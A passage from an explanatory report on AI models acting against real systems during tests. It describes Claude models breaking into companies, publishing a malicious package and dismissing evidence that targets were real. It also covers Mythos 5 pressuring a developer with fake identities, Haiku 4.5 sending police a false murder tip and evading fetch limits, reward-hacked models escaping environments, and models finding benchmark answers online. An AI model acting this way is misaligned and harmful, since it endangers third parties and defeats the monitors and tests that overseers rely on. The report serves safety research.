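The rate of six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, is a poor estimate of how often a connected model misbehaves, because many of the runs may have had no internet connection. The review also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August and which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else as serious.

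| Model | What it did | Who was affected | How it responded to signs that the targets were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Third parties | Anthropic had not studied this in depth by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data and deleted records | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but continued in all four runs |
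| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public registry | 15 systems that installed it, including one at a security company, whose database the model then entered | Argued that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an application | One company | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

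In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developer doesn't want. The company reasoned that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise.

On 9 September, Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude had written. After a longer analysis, it attributed the models' behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing.

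Mythos 5 is the clearest case. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, and never reconsidered, even when real systems began to install the package.

Anthropic tested whether this stated belief explained the attack. Researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from various points in the transcript. Stronger signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another test, the researchers showed separate copies of the model individual outputs from the incident without the earlier transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise that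 the system was real.

Researchers used the same method to recheck the most encouraging finding from July, that the research model had stopped once it identified its target as real. When they restarted the model from the transcript, it usually carried on attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so roughly 30% of the time. But before doing harm, the models always stated that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The 30% figure may therefore overstate how often the newer models would attack a real company.

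Anthropic called the four incidents serious and more severe than any misbehaviour in its earlier system cards. It did not consider them a new kind of misalignment, since the models never pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff.

### A test with deliberate internet access

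The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar exercise in July with the internet connection open on purpose. It ran several models on the same cybersecurity challenge, for a total of 122 runs. In ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5's 43 attempts, a rate of 21%. The tenth came from the other 79 attempts. This suggests a large difference between models, but every attempt used the same challenge, so the 21% doesn't apply to other tasks.

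In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure a developer. The code could have spread to the project's users, but the developer refused it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The institute also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

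AISI accepted part of the blame. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and had not told the models to avoid the internet. AISI also didn't know at first when the model understood that its actions were real. Even so, the institute described behaviour "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", according to the cybersecurity news site The Record.

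AISI later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so it had the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

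### Forms, fees and fetch limits

The summer's incidents all came from exercises in which people had asked the models to break into something, but other cases arose from more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits in its own fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

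The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it opened a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It used the tip form to write that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description and the model had seen no one.

Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But they didn't prohibit submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports. A person would probably have understood that sending a false murder tip wasn't allowed, but no item on the list clearly covered it.

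The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police first heard of it when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the submission. The police department called the delay unacceptable and added that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

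Anthropic said the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact and considered them significantly less severe than the break-ins. The comparison is reasonable, since nobody is known to have lost data or money through the tip. But the tip's impact was limited partly because a spam filter caught it. If it had reached a detective, the same action could have taken up hours of police time or cast suspicion on someone who lived nearby.

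The company calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction when it should stop instead. Persistence makes an agent useful when the obstacle is a broken link or a badly worded search, but the model has to distinguish these from obstacles that a site owner put there on purpose, such as a fee.

These cases count against the first premise of the read-only argument in different ways. The offline tests relied on a technical barrier that someone had set up wrongly. In Philadelphia, the tool could submit forms, and the only safeguard was a written list of prohibited actions. The fetch tool had built-in limits, but Claude found a way around them. WebGPT's designers had relied on both a narrow set of actions and the model's limited abilities, and the second protection weakens as models improve.

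### Misconfiguration or conduct

One view is that the setup of the tests was to blame, rather than the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* states this bluntly: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the instructions falsely stated that the model was offline and didn't specify which systems it could attack. The model's task was to break into computers, and one of the fictional targets shared its name with a real company. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked.

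The mistaken claim about internet access can't fully explain the incidents. AISI had opened its connection deliberately, and Haiku 4.5 was working on ordinary web pages, not hacking a simulated network. In Anthropic's tests, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the models had plenty of time to notice that the internet was real.

One way to separate the two explanations is to correct the model's information and see whether its behaviour changes. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Better instructions would probably have prevented much of the harm in that case. Neither Anthropic's edits nor AISI's statement about a real person changed Mythos 5's behaviour much, so its conduct is mostly to blame.

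That conduct may have come partly from flaws in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that score well. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could score well by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models went as far. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

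The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, and their conduct explains much of what they did there. The barrier therefore has to withstand hours of attempts by a model that looks for ways around obstacles. Checking the connection once before each test would be enough if misconfiguration were the whole problem, but such a model will find gaps that the check misses.

### How the developers responded

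Anthropic's first changes, announced on 31 August, addressed both explanations. Cybersecurity tests now run without internet access by default, and testers should verify the isolation before every test. They should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, since agents that can't find one often look outside the exercise.

Instructions should state what is off limits as a command, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, a model may conclude that whatever it reaches is simulated. A command still applies if the connection is open by mistake.

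Anthropic also added monitoring software that can block an action before it happens, and in its tests this software reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. Separate monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled them too.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic went further in October and ended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The restriction is to last until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

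In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped using live internet access in frontier training and that its models now work with stored pages instead. Live access carries a particular risk during training because an attempt that succeeds by changing a real website makes later attempts more likely to do the same, as the WebGPT researchers warned.

### What a stored web keeps and loses

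A stored web is a collection of saved pages on the developer's own computers. A model can search it, open pages and follow links between them, but its requests never reach the live sites, so it cannot send a false tip to a police department through it or leak private data to an outside server by including the data in a web address.

A stored copy of the web has most of what a model needs to answer research questions. If it includes the regional newspaper's article about the fishing museum, a model can find the year 1931 there as it would online. BrowseComp-Plus showed that agents can carry out long searches in a fixed collection, and models are easier to compare when the pages don't change.

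A saved copy of the web from October can't contain November's news, and it may hold old versions of pages that have since changed. Users can be given an old version even when they think they are reading the live web. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a developer who asked about size limits in the messaging service Slack. Claude insisted that the official documentation gave 101 rows and 10,000 characters, when the current page gave 201 and 20,000. The fetch tool had probably returned a saved copy. Claude linked to the correct page, so the citation didn't show that the figures were out of date.

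Forms don't work either. A saved copy of the museum's booking page shows the boxes for a name and a date, but no server behind it can check whether any tickets are left. Developers can build imitation websites that respond to forms, but each takes work, and real sites vary far more. A model trained only on saved pages and a few imitations would get little practice at handling unexpected errors, or at deciding when to stop and ask before pressing "submit".

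Realism is harder to replace. If no page is newer than a certain date, or many links are broken, a model may infer that it is being tested. Its behaviour then becomes weaker evidence of what it would do online. Anthropic had the same problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident. Training on thousands of harmless imitation sites could make this worse if it teaches a model that submitting a form has no consequences.

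Live access gives more realistic evidence about a model's conduct, but it exposes other people to risks they haven't agreed to, as AISI's test showed. A developer could use stored pages for most training and testing, and reserve live access for a few closely supervised runs on sites whose owners have given permission.

A stored web gives developers less reason to connect a model to the internet, because the model can do much of its work without a connection. It does not remove false or hostile text, since a saved page can contain the same planted instructions as the original. It also protects outsiders only while the isolation holds, and isolation failed in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which were supposed to be offline too.

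### Finding a test's answers online

Live search also makes it harder to measure what models can do. Researchers often publish their test questions with the answers, and other people quote examples in papers and blog posts. A model with a search tool may find these pages during the test, even if they were posted only the day before, and copy the answer. The test then measures whether the model could find the answer online instead of the skill it was designed to measure.

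Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI measured this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They gave Perplexity's search agents three widely used tests of knowledge and reasoning. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found copies of the test data, with correct answers, on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

The effect on a whole test is much smaller:

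change in the overall score ≤ 3% × 15% ≈ 0.5 percentage points

This covers only copies on one platform. Blocking Hugging Face also removes legitimate pages, which may explain some of the fall. But a model could have found the same answers elsewhere after the block, which would make the measured effect too small.

Anthropic found a similar problem with BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) identified 11 affected questions out of 1,266. In nine, the model had come across leaked answers while searching. In the other two, it had worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers from the test's published materials. Anthropic reran the 11 questions with relevant search results blocked, and the overall score fell from 86.8% to 86.6%, a difference of about three questions.

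That correction is too small to explain BrowseComp scores above 90%, but it could matter in a close ranking. In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, the top two models were 0.7 points apart, or about nine questions. The number of affected questions could also grow as more people discuss the test online and as models get better at recognising it.

Blocking pages that mention a test's name catches the obvious leaks but misses copies that leave the name out. A fixed collection of pages gives researchers more control, since they can search all of it for the test's questions and answers before the test begins. They still have to keep the pages that contain the evidence, because a model needs those to find the answers legitimately. A fixed collection can't protect against answers that a model learned in training, so researchers also need to write new questions from time to time.
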